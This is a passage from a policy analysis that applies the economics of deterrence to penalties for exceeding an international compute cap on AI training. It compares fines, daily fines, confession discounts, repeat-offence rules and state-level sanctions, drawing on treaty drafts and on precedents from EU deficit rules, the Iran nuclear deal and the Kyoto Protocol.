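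Prison sentences can rise with the overrun, so they can punish a 100x run more than a 10x run even after the company's fine has stopped rising. But prison is a poor response to an innocent mistake. Polinsky and Shavell find that punishments that are costly to impose, such as prison, work better when they depend on fault, partly because people can avoid them by behaving properly. A prison term should therefore require proof that the person knew the run would exceed the cap, and should apply only to overruns well above what measurement error could explain. Knowledge will often be hard to prove in a large company, where many people approve parts of a run and few see the total.

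Deleting the model would take away the gain itself, so it would cost the developer more after a larger run.

Dissolution is the highest penalty available against a company, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act proposed by Sanders and Casar would use it for any violation. Dissolution adds a great deal to a $1.5 billion fine if the company is worth $100 billion, but nothing if the fine would already bankrupt the company, because limited liability caps the owners' loss at their investment, which they would lose either way.

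Dissolution is all or nothing, so a company's penalty can't increase once its breach is large enough to trigger dissolution. If the law dissolves any company that trains above 10x, a company already past 10x faces no further penalty for going to 43x. A 40x threshold would leave smaller breaches to fines and suspensions, but it would be too high if a 20x run is already dangerous. Wherever the legislature sets the threshold, prison sentences that keep rising above it would still give the people in charge a reason to stop.

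## Giving a developer already over the cap a reason to stop

The penalty schedules so far treat the size of a training run as something the developer decides once. In practice a run lasts weeks or months, and the developer can stop it on any day. A penalty affects that daily choice only if stopping makes the penalty smaller.

### When the developer already owes the fine

Suppose the running example has a flat fine of $2.5 billion, which is just enough to make the developer comply when it plans its run. Partway through a run meant to be lawful, its engineers find that they left some synthetic data out of the count and that the model is already at 1.3 times the cap. At a 50% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $1,250 million whether they stop or not. If they stop, the developer gains $111 million, for an expected loss of $1,139 million. If they continue to 43 times the cap, it gains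 $1,213 million and the expected loss falls to $37 million. The flat fine therefore gives the developer a reason to turn a small accidental breach into a very large one.

If the fine rose at the constant rate of $849 million per multiple of the cap, the developer would stop, because going from 1.3x to 2x would add $297 million to its expected penalty and only $180 million to its gain. The fine reaches its $1.5 billion ceiling at about 2.8x, and past that point a developer has no more reason to stop than it would under a flat fine.

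Deliberate breaches can grow in the same way. A developer that planned a 2x run may extend it if the model turns out better than forecast, or if it hears that a rival has gone further. Fast clusters also cross the cap early in a run. A developer with 124,000 chips, enough to finish a 43x run in 100 days, passes the cap on the third day, and a flat fine gives it no reason to stop during the remaining 97 days.

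### Hiding the first breach

*Marginal Deterrence When Offenders Act Sequentially* (Friehe and Miceli, 2014) models an offender who commits one offence and then decides whether to commit a worse one, such as a kidnapper who may kill the victim. After the first offence, the offender sees how strong the evidence is. The second offence brings no further gain but may make capture less likely, so the offender commits it only if it lowers the expected punishment.

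Shavell and Wilde had found that both offences should carry the maximum fine if the authority can search for each separately. In the sequential model, an offender who commits both still faces the maximum, but the best fine for the first offence alone is often lower. In one numerical example, offenders can pay at most 10, and the first offence does harm of 0.5 and the second 0.8. The best fine is 6.05 for the first offence alone and 10 for both. This reduction is large given that only about 1% of offenders in the example go on to the second offence. If the second offence does harm of only 0.1, the best fine is 10 in either case.

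For a compute cap, concealment is the closest match to the second offence. A longer run fits less well because it makes the model more valuable. Suppose a developer would owe $600 million for an overrun that inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting. Falsifying the chip records would cut that chance to 15%, and the maximum fine for both offences together is $1.5 billion. Falsifying lowers the expected penalty from $300 million to $225 million, so the developer does it. The authority cannot raise the maximum, so to deter falsification it would have to cut the fine for the overrun alone to below $450 million.

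In the model, offenders who have left strong evidence are the most likely to commit the second offence. Similarly, a developer would be most tempted to alter its records when it heard inspectors were coming. If the authority copies the records during the run, the developer has much less to falsify.

### Fines by the day

A daily fine could give the developer a reason to stop, because it grows for as long as the breach lasts. But one US Senate bill, which Mills (2026) describes in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, sets a maximum of $250,000 a day, so the fine for a 90-day run would be at most $22.5 million, however many chips the developer uses.

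The next table shows the developer's best run under three daily fines. The two higher fines come from a House bill on an AI "kill switch". According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, the bill would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for violations and up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 29,000 H100 chips perform as much compute as the cap allows every ten days, and 290,000 chips do so every day. The fine starts when the run crosses the cap, and the chance of detection is 50%.

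| Daily fine | Best run with 29,000 chips | Best run with 290,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43x | 43x |
| $250,000 | 39x | 43x |
| $2m | 22x | 39x |
| $20m | 3.9x | 22x |

The same daily fine restrains the slower developer much more, although the faster one can do more damage before anyone intervenes.

A charge on each further unit of computation avoids this. A rate of $20 million per multiple of the cap comes to $2 million a day for the smaller cluster and $20 million a day for the larger one, and both developers stop at about 22x. A drafter who has to use daily fines could get the same result by making each day's fine proportional to the computation the site performs that day. A fixed daily amount makes more sense where the harm depends on time, as when a developer refuses to let inspectors in.

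Fixed daily fines may be too low to enforce an order to halt. Suppose the authority discovers the run at 5x the cap and orders the developer to stop. With 290,000 chips, the developer can add another multiple of the cap in a day, which is still worth about $77 million to it after computing costs. If it could keep the model, it would pay a certain fine of $20 million a day and continue to about 14x. The fine would have to exceed $77 million a day to stop the run at 5x, and $424 million a day to stop it just above the cap.

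The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would set a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day for breaching an emergency order and make wilful violations a crime, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The criminal penalty is probably the stronger deterrent, because a manager who has received a shutdown order cannot plausibly claim ignorance.

### Discounts for confessing

A charge per FLOP gives the developer a reason to stop but not to tell anyone. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show how an authority can encourage offenders to report themselves without weakening deterrence. Anyone who confesses pays a reduced fine equal to the expected penalty for keeping quiet. Confessing then costs an offender no more than silence, and a person deciding whether to offend faces the same expected cost as before. The authority saves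 money because it does not have to investigate people who confess. If the full fine is s and the chance of detection is p, then

reduced fine = p × s

discount = (1 − p) × s

In the running example, the full fine for a 2x run at the constant rate is $849 million. If the chance of detection is 50%, a developer that confesses should pay about half that, or $424 million. A developer offered a smaller discount would do better to keep quiet, while one offered a larger discount may plan to breach the cap and then confess, as the table shows.

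| Discount for confessing | Developer's best run | Profit after confessing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Complies | – |
| 60% | 1.2x | $10m |
| 75% | 2.0x | $79m |
| 90% | 4.6x | $321m |

The discount has to be exactly 50% here because $849 million is the lowest constant rate that deters every overrun. At a higher rate, such as $1.2 billion per multiple, any discount from 50% to about 64% would lead developers to confess without making a breach worthwhile.

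Kaplow and Shavell add that the discount should depend on how much evidence the authority already has. Once inspectors have asked for a site's records and the chance of detection is 90%, a 10% discount is enough. If the discount stayed at 50%, developers would have little reason to confess until inspectors arrived. They think discounts in practice are often too small, even where offenders have a good chance of escaping punishment.

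A discount like this does not fix the problem with a flat fine. The developer that reached 1.3x by mistake would still owe $1.25 billion after a 50% discount for confessing, so it would rather continue to 43x. It would stop and report only if the reduced fine were below $148 million, a discount of about 94%. But if that 94% discount applied to every overrun, a developer could train at 43x, confess and keep more than $1 billion.

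The authority can be more generous to a developer that gives up what it gained. Developers save copies of a model during training, so this developer could report the mistake, delete everything it trained after crossing the cap and return to the last copy from below it. It would then have spent about $3 million on computing and gained nothing from the overrun. The authority could waive the whole fine without making a planned breach profitable. Even under the flat fine, the developer would prefer this to an expected loss of $37 million at 43x. The offer should end as soon as inspectors discover the run. Otherwise a developer could breach the cap and go back to the old copy only if caught.

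Developers might also confess to less than they did. Kaplow and Shavell's answer is to keep examining some of those who confess, and to impose the maximum penalty on anyone who lied. The share to examine is

(highest reduced fine − reduced fine paid) / (maximum fine − reduced fine paid)

With a maximum fine of $1.5 billion and reduced fines of up to $750 million, the authority would examine 50% of developers that report no breach, 49% of those that report a 1.1x run and 30% of those that report a 2x run. It would not need to examine developers that already pay the highest reduced fine, because they have nothing to gain by understating their overrun.

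How much enforcement effort confessions save depends on how the authority looks for breaches. Kaplow and Shavell point out that confessions save little when police watch traffic from the roadside, because the same number of officers still have to watch the other drivers. Confessions also save little at a declared site where inspectors read every chip's records. They save more at undeclared sites, which inspectors would otherwise have to find. An early confession also improves safety, because it lets the authority secure the model before training finishes.

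### The halt-and-report rule in the MIRI draft

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues requires a state that discovers a run already over a threshold to report it to the treaty's technical body and halt it if it is still in progress. The run may resume only with the body's approval. The body can also pause a run it is monitoring if the model shows worrying capabilities or behaviour. It can ask for saved copies of the model, which would help it check that a developer had gone back to an earlier copy.

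This duty falls on the state, so national law still has to give the developer a reason to stop and report. The clause also sets no deadline. A site with 290,000 chips performs about 10^25 FLOP a day, which is ten times the treaty's cap, so national law should require the developer to halt within hours.

The chance of approval gives a developer less to lose by reporting an honest mistake. But a developer could start without permission and apply later, when it has a promising half-trained model to show. To prevent this, the body should refuse any run it would have refused beforehand, and the developer should still owe the fine for the computation it used without approval.

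### Larger breaches and repeated ones

The law has to distinguish a larger breach from a repeated one, because a developer that halts one run may later start another. If a developer resumes a paused run, the additional compute goes into the same model, so the authority should treat this as one breach with a growing overrun. Training a second model past the cap is a repeated breach.

Many laws punish repeat offenders more heavily, but economists have found this hard to justify. *Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties* (Miceli, 2012) reviews their attempts. If the fine for an offence already equals the harm, a second offence that does the same harm calls for the same fine. In standard models, the best penalty generally stays level or falls with each offence. Some economists justify rising penalties by assuming that a first offence may be an accident, while a second is more likely to be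 deliberate. That assumption fits a compute cap quite well, because a developer can exceed the cap slightly by miscounting.

Miceli's own explanation is that the authority does not know how much each offender gains. Punishment is costly, and some offenders will offend whatever the penalty. The authority may therefore save money by starting with a low penalty and raising it only for people who offend again. In the simplest case, this is better than a heavy first penalty if

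share who can be deterred × harm < share who cannot × cost of punishing one offender

A compute cap probably fails this test. Suppose four developers in five can be deterred and a breach does $1 billion of expected harm. The cap would pass only if punishing one developer cost society more than $4 billion, and collecting a fine costs far less. Under Miceli's model, the first breach should therefore carry a heavy penalty.

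Raising penalties for repetition can also undermine marginal deterrence. Basili and Nicita, in *Marginal Deterrence and Escalating Penalties*, illustrate this with five offences that carry fines from €20 to €100, plus €20 for each repetition of the same offence. An offender who has paid €80 for the second-worst offence would owe €100 for repeating it, the same as for committing the worst offence for the first time. The worst offence brings a larger gain, so the offender commits that instead.

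In this table, the drafter could avoid the problem by adding €20 for any earlier offence, whatever its type, because the gaps between the fines would stay the same. That no longer works once the highest fine reaches the legal maximum, as the next table shows for the running example. The assumed fines are $400 million for runs up to 2x, $1.8 billion for runs up to 10x and $2.3 billion, the legal maximum, for larger ones. The second run is worth as much to the developer as the first. Profits are in millions of dollars, at a 50% chance of detection except in the last column.

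| Size of run | First breach | Second breach, fines tripled up to the maximum | Second breach, same fines plus a six-month suspension | Second breach, same fines and 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 91 | −309 | −209 | −69 |
| 10x | 10 | −240 | −290 | −710 |
| 43x | 63 | 63 | −237 | −857 |

The developer's first breach is a 2x run. If the law triples the fine for a second breach, as New York and Illinois triple their maximums, another 2x run loses money. The fine for a 43x run is already at the maximum, so the higher penalty for repeat breaches removes the developer's reason to keep the second breach small, and it chooses a 43x run.

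Basili and Nicita recommend a different kind of penalty for repeat offences. They base this on the points system for driving offences, in which fines depend on the offence and drivers who collect too many points lose their licence for a time. For a compute cap, the fine could depend on the size of the overrun, and a second breach of any size could bring a suspension from training. At the $100 million a month assumed earlier, a six-month suspension has an expected cost of $300 million, so any second breach loses money.

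Closer inspection may work even better. Miceli notes that authorities are likely to pursue repeat offenders more vigorously, which is one reason some models favour lower penalties for them. If keeping inspectors at a developer's sites after a first breach raises the chance of detection to 90%, the original fines are enough to deter a second breach. The expected penalty also rises most for the largest runs, which strengthens marginal deterrence. But a developer under close watch at its known sites may move its next run to a site the inspectors do not know about.

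## Grading the response when a state breaks the limit

A penalty schedule needs an authority that can make a developer pay. No court can collect a fine from an unwilling government, so when a state breaks the cap, or protects a firm that does, other states must punish it and absorb some of the harm themselves. They may decide that a small breach is not worth punishing. Current treaty drafts on superintelligence include little about how the response should grow with the breach. Earlier limits on government deficits, uranium and greenhouse gases suggest that states often leave severe penalties unused.

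### Punishments that cost the punisher

Trade sanctions, unlike fines, destroy income on both sides, and a military strike can start a war. A government that is thinking of breaking the cap knows this and discounts the threat. The expected penalty therefore needs another factor:

expected penalty = p × q × S

Here p is the chance of detection, q is the chance that other states carry out the punishment once they have confirmed the breach, and S is the harm the punishment does to the violator. Between states, q may be low, and it probably falls when the punishment is out of proportion to the breach.

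Suppose the developer in the running example belongs to a state that receives the gains and would suffer the sanctions. The table compares a treaty that threatens $20 billion of sanctions for any breach with one that grades its sanctions. All the sanctions and probabilities are assumptions, including a 50% chance of detection. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Size of run | Gain net of computing cost | Chance that others impose the $20bn | State's profit | Graded sanctions | Chance that others impose them | State's profit |
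|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 291 | 2% | 91 | 1,000 | 80% | −109 |
| 10x | 910 | 10% | −90 | 5,000 | 60% | −590 |
| 43x | 1,213 | 50% | −3,787 | 20,000 | 50% | −3,787 |

The larger threat leaves the 2x run profitable because hardly any state would carry out the threat. Sanctions of $1 billion deter the run because other states would probably impose them. A lower penalty for small breaches usually weakens general deterrence in national law, but between states it can strengthen general deterrence by making the threat believable.

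The figures leave out military value, which could be worth far more than $20 billion to a government that expects a decisive lead over its rivals.

A government can also shield a private company by hiding the training run, reimbursing the fine or never imposing one. A treaty should therefore take the government's conduct into account. If the government stops the run, reports it and penalises the company, other states have little reason to punish the country as well. But if it protects the company, they should treat the breach as the government's own.

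### The enforcement articles of the MIRI draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves the punishment of companies and researchers to each government. Article IX requires governments to pass the necessary laws and set penalties proportionate to the severity of the violation and strong enough to deter. But it applies only to restricted research, such as work on much more efficient training methods or better AI chips. Article IV, which requires governments to prohibit training runs above the cap, doesn't mention penalties for the developer.

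The penalty clause therefore covers a laboratory that works on training methods designed to evade the compute thresholds, since those count as restricted research, but oddly not a company that openly trains at 100 times the cap with ordinary methods. Most governments would presumably punish the company anyway, but a government that wanted to protect it could set a token fine and still claim to have prohibited the run.

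In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) acknowledges that the agreement "does not specify enforcement mechanisms in detail" and suggests that penalties for banned research could include prison. Scher estimates that criminalising frontier research would reduce effort on it to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. For training runs, the simplest fix would be to extend the penalty clause in Article IX to breaches of Article IV and list the size of the overrun as a measure of severity.

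When one government accuses another of a breach, Article XI gives the accused government 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that doesn't settle the matter, the treaty's Executive Council can investigate. If it finds a violation, it may require extra monitoring or restrictions, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the protective actions in Article XII. These responses are listed roughly from mild to severe, but the Council may choose any of them for any violation.

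Scher and colleagues modelled this list on the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, which gives more guidance. Under the convention, a state that fails to correct a problem in time can lose rights and privileges. Serious damage to the convention's purpose can lead to collective measures, and particularly grave cases go to the United Nations. A compute treaty could copy these three levels and tie each to a multiple of the cap.

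Such criteria do not guarantee a proportionate response. Using chemical weapons is about the gravest possible breach of the convention, but after investigators concluded that Syria's air force had used them, the members responded in 2021 with one of the mildest measures available, suspending Syria's voting rights.

The Council's voting rule is a bigger obstacle. Its first members would be the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says it acts by unanimous consensus. The draft does not require an accused member to stand aside, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself or a short-notice inspection of its own sites. Weak powers over disputes are not unusual in arms control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article VI* notes that the nuclear test ban treaty's bodies cannot impose a resolution either.

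If one of the two powers blocks the Council, the other can still act alone under Article XII. Except in emergencies, it should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, where both powers have a veto. As a last resort, it may sabotage a project, seize chips or destroy them. The action must be "necessary and proportionate" to prevent the prohibited activity, and must end once that activity stops.

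The severity of the response under Article XII therefore depends on what it takes to stop the violator, not on how far the violator exceeded the cap. This gives a state a good reason to halt. But a state that halts at 100 times the cap may face no harsher a response than one that halts at 1.1 times, unless other states treat its model as a continuing threat.

### One legal class for every overrun

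*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is closely related to the MIRI draft and has the same gap. Its Article IX calls for proportionate penalties for restricted research, but Article IV sets none for training.

Under the book's *Article II*, anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The MIRI draft contains the same presumption. Article XII permits protective action against activities with that aim. A training run at 1.1 times the cap therefore starts in the same legal class as one at 100 times, and other states could consider using force against either.

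There is a reasonable case for the presumption, because outsiders can rarely prove what a secretive developer intends and nobody knows how much computation would be too much. Without the presumption, a government could delay any response by arguing about its intentions while the training run continued. But the presumption also applies to a developer that exceeded the limit because it miscounted its synthetic data.

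The main restraint is the book's *Article XII*, which requires protective actions to be necessary and proportionate. The state taking the action first judges whether it meets this standard, and the Executive Council reviews it afterwards. A violator therefore cannot know in advance how much worse the response to a larger run would be.

A drafter could keep most of the benefit of the presumption by limiting it to runs above twice the cap and to smaller overruns that a state hides or continues after an order to halt. Other overruns would still be breaches, but they would lead to the milder responses in Article XI.

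The two drafts have different voting rules. The Executive Council in the book's treaty has 15 members, five of them the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and makes most decisions by majority. An accused great power would have only one vote, so the Council could impose moderate penalties, such as ordering it to accept monitoring or give up chips, but that power may ignore them. Scher and colleagues instead give the United States and China the decisive votes because no agreement would work without them.

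### Europe's formula for excessive deficits

The European Union has tried using a formula to set penalties on states. Its members are supposed to keep their budget deficits at or below 3% of gross domestic product (GDP). According to the European Parliament's *Excessive deficit procedure*, the original 1997 rule for countries that use the euro required a government under sanctions to lodge an interest-free deposit of 0.2% of GDP plus a tenth of the excess deficit, capped at 0.5% of GDP. The deposit would normally become a fine if the government had not corrected the deficit within two years.

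A deficit of 4% of GDP led to a deposit of 0.3% of GDP, and a deficit of 6% led to the maximum of 0.5%. A government heading for a deficit of 7% therefore faced no larger deposit if it ran one of 10%. Below 6%, the deposit rose slowly, by €10 for each extra €100 of borrowing. If the government could borrow at 4%, depositing that €10 without interest cost it 40 cents a year.

The amounts were still large for a whole country. Hansard (1997) records a British minister's estimate that the maximum for the United Kingdom would have been about £3.7 billion if it had joined the euro. *Council Regulation (EC) No 1467/97* (Council of the European Union, 1997) justifies the prescribed scale by the need for legal certainty. Governments without excessive deficits would share the fines, which would help offset the burden of punishing.

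Even so, in its first 25 years the procedure never led to a fine for an excessive deficit. In November 2003 France and Germany both had deficits of around 4%, and the other finance ministers suspended the procedures against them. Many of those ministers could expect to need the same leniency one day. A 2011 reform made it harder for governments to block a fine once the European Commission had recommended one. In 2016 the Commission recommended fines of zero for Spain and Portugal, which had failed to correct their deficits.

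The EU fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 because officials in the Valencia region had misreported spending. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Decision of 29 June 2012 on investigations and fines* (2012) caps fines for manipulating statistics at 0.2% of GDP, or roughly €2 billion for Spain, so the fine was around 1% of the maximum. Ministers may have found it easier to impose because it was small. They may also have thought false accounts were harder to excuse than a deficit during a weak economy.

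In 2024 the Council of the European Union replaced the formula with a fine of up to 0.05% of GDP every six months until the government takes effective action. The European Commission says the reform reduces the sanctions and makes them more gradual. At the maximum rate, the payments would reach 0.5% of GDP after five years of inaction. They add up with delay, like the daily fines in some AI bills, but no longer rise by formula with the deficit.

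A smaller first payment should be easier to impose, but governments have not yet shown that they will use it. The European Commission's *Recommendations to end excessive deficit in 8 countries* (2024) covers Belgium, France, Hungary, Italy, Malta, Poland, Romania and Slovakia, but recommendations come several steps before any fine.

In a compute treaty, the slope of the penalty schedule matters only if governments apply the penalties. When q is close to zero, even a steep schedule does almost nothing to discourage a larger breach.

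### Iran's steps past its limits

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers set numerical limits much like a compute cap. Iran could keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, measured as uranium hexafluoride, and could enrich it to no more than 3.67%. Weapons typically need uranium enriched to about 90%. In return, the United Nations and the governments involved lifted many of their sanctions.

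The main penalty was a procedure called snapback. Any participant could notify the UN Security Council of a significant breach, and all the earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A single permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not protect Iran. Individual governments could restore some of their own sanctions, but the UN sanctions could only return all together. Iran had also said it would treat their return as grounds to stop observing the limits.

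| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | The United States leaves the deal and begins restoring its own sanctions, although inspectors report that Iran is complying |
| July 2019 | Iran exceeds the 300 kg limit, then enriches to about 4.5% |
| November 2019 | Iran resumes enrichment at Fordow, an underground site |
| January 2021 | Iran enriches to 20% |
| April 2021 | Iran enriches to 60% |
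| June 2025 | With Iran's stockpile at almost 50 times the limit, Israel and then the United States bomb its nuclear sites |
| August 2025 | Britain, France and Germany trigger snapback |
| September 2025 | The UN sanctions return |

One explanation is that the penalty was all-or-nothing. The European governments did not want to restore every UN sanction over a few kilograms of uranium, especially since that would probably have ended the deal. In January 2020 they opened the deal's dispute procedure but did not take the case to the Security Council. Iran could keep taking steps that were each too small to justify the full penalty.

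The rival explanation is that Iran used the overruns to bargain after the American withdrawal. Iran had observed the main limits for more than three years under the same penalty, and exceeded them only after it had lost much of what the deal gave it. Iranian officials described the early steps as reversible and offered to undo them in return for sanctions relief. If this explanation is right, a finer scale of penalties might not have prevented the overruns.

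The American withdrawal explains why the overruns began better than the all-or-nothing penalty does. The penalty helps explain why they continued for six years before the UN sanctions returned, although the European governments also hoped to revive the deal. The snapback came when it did because the power to use it was due to expire in October 2025.

In the simple model of a flat fine, a violator goes straight to the size of breach it prefers. Iran instead moved in stages, as a state might if it did not know which step would bring a response. Other states would face the same problem of staged breaches under a compute cap if a 1.1x run went unanswered and a 1.3x run followed.

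Scher and colleagues cite Iran as a precedent for their protective actions. Iran faced severe measures, including UN sanctions, the Stuxnet cyberattack on its centrifuges and the 2025 air strikes. A compute treaty could also apply the snapback voting rule, which brought back the UN sanctions, to mild penalties. A penalty would take effect once the treaty's technical body confirmed a breach, unless every Council member agreed to waive it. An accused power could not veto the penalty, although it might still refuse to comply, as Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise the return of the sanctions.

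### Kyoto's 1.3 tonnes

The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty adopted in 1997, set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012. For each tonne over its limit, a country would lose 1.3 tonnes from its allowance for the next period, a constant rate with no ceiling on the total.

The rate was not severe. The first tonne only made up for the excess, so the penalty was the remaining 0.3 tonnes. Over a five-year period, that is like borrowing emissions at about 5.4% interest a year.

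A more serious weakness was that a country had to accept a limit for the next period before anyone could deduct the penalty from it. The country could bargain for a looser limit to offset the penalty, or refuse a limit altogether. The economist Scott Barrett criticised the arrangement for relying on countries to punish themselves. Japan and Russia took no targets for the second period, although both had met their targets for the first.

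Canada announced its withdrawal in December 2011, when its emissions were well above its limit and its environment minister put the cost of complying at about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect a year later, before anyone had calculated a deduction. The countries that stayed met their limits, several by buying credits from abroad, so the 1.3 rule has never been applied.

The Kyoto Protocol's enforcement body used a smaller penalty when it suspended Greece in 2008 and Bulgaria in 2010 from emissions trading because their emissions reporting did not meet the rules. It restored their rights after they fixed the problems. Suspension did almost no harm to the other members, and the two governments wanted to trade again.

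The MIRI draft makes leaving much harder than Kyoto did. A state must give 12 months' notice, hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and remain subject to protective actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept developing weapons despite sanctions.

They also mention stronger options, such as switches that let the United States and China each shut down the other's chips, or hardware licences that several countries have to renew. These would let other states impose a penalty without the violator's cooperation. If a switch could disable only part of a cluster, or a licence could lapse for a fixed time, those states could match the penalty to the size of the overrun.

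### Graduated sanctions among neighbours and rivals

The best-known evidence for starting with mild penalties comes from *Governing the Commons* (1990), in which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations. Where the arrangements lasted, people who broke the rules usually faced penalties graduated according to the seriousness and circumstances of the offence. In some Japanese villages, guards demanded cash and saké from people they caught breaking the rules on common land.

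Ostrom's explanation is that most people will follow a rule if they believe others do too. A small penalty shows the offender that somebody noticed and reassures everyone else that cheating is not worthwhile. A heavy penalty on someone who made a mistake or faced an emergency may only cause resentment. Unlike the parents in the Haifa day-care centres, the villagers knew that heavier penalties could follow, including the loss of their rights to the resource.

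The evidence comes from case studies, so we can't tell from it whether graduated sanctions made the arrangements last. Communities whose members already trusted each other may have managed with lighter penalties. The evidence is even weaker for states, because neighbours can watch each other easily, expect to share the same pasture for decades, and can survive the loss of one load of hay. The United States and China would suspect each other of hiding data centres, and each might take a mild response as weakness. A single large training run could also matter more than years of compliance.

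Ostrom's approach is therefore most useful for small overruns at declared sites, where a breach may be a mistake and other governments can check that it has ended. The MIRI draft already contains mild penalties that could work there. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve training runs that are below the cap but large enough to need monitoring. If either country exceeded the cap, the other could withhold approval of its runs without a Council vote, for a period that depends on the size of the overrun. The country being penalized might retaliate in the same way, so the treaty should set the length of the penalty in advance.

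Requiring a state to leave chips idle would be a stronger penalty, and the draft already provides for inspectors to verify that chips stay switched off. A treaty could require the state to forgo a fixed multiple of the excess computation. At the running example's price of $10 million per 10^25 FLOP, a ratio of 85 to one would cost the state about $850 million for each multiple of the cap by which a run exceeds it. That is almost the same as the constant rate that makes every overrun lose money. A site with 290,000 H100s would have to stay idle for about nine days after a run at 1.1 times the cap, 85 days after a run at twice the cap, and more than two years after a run at 10 times the cap.

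Ordering a state to switch off chips would mostly hurt the violator, and other states would not have to cut off trade. The penalty would reach a ceiling for the largest overruns, because a state can switch off only the chips it has. It would also fail against a government that is racing to build superintelligence and ignores the order. But if a government refuses a nine-day shutdown of a site after a run at 1.1 times the cap, other states learn early that it may not intend to return to the cap, and they can prepare a stronger response while the overrun is still small.
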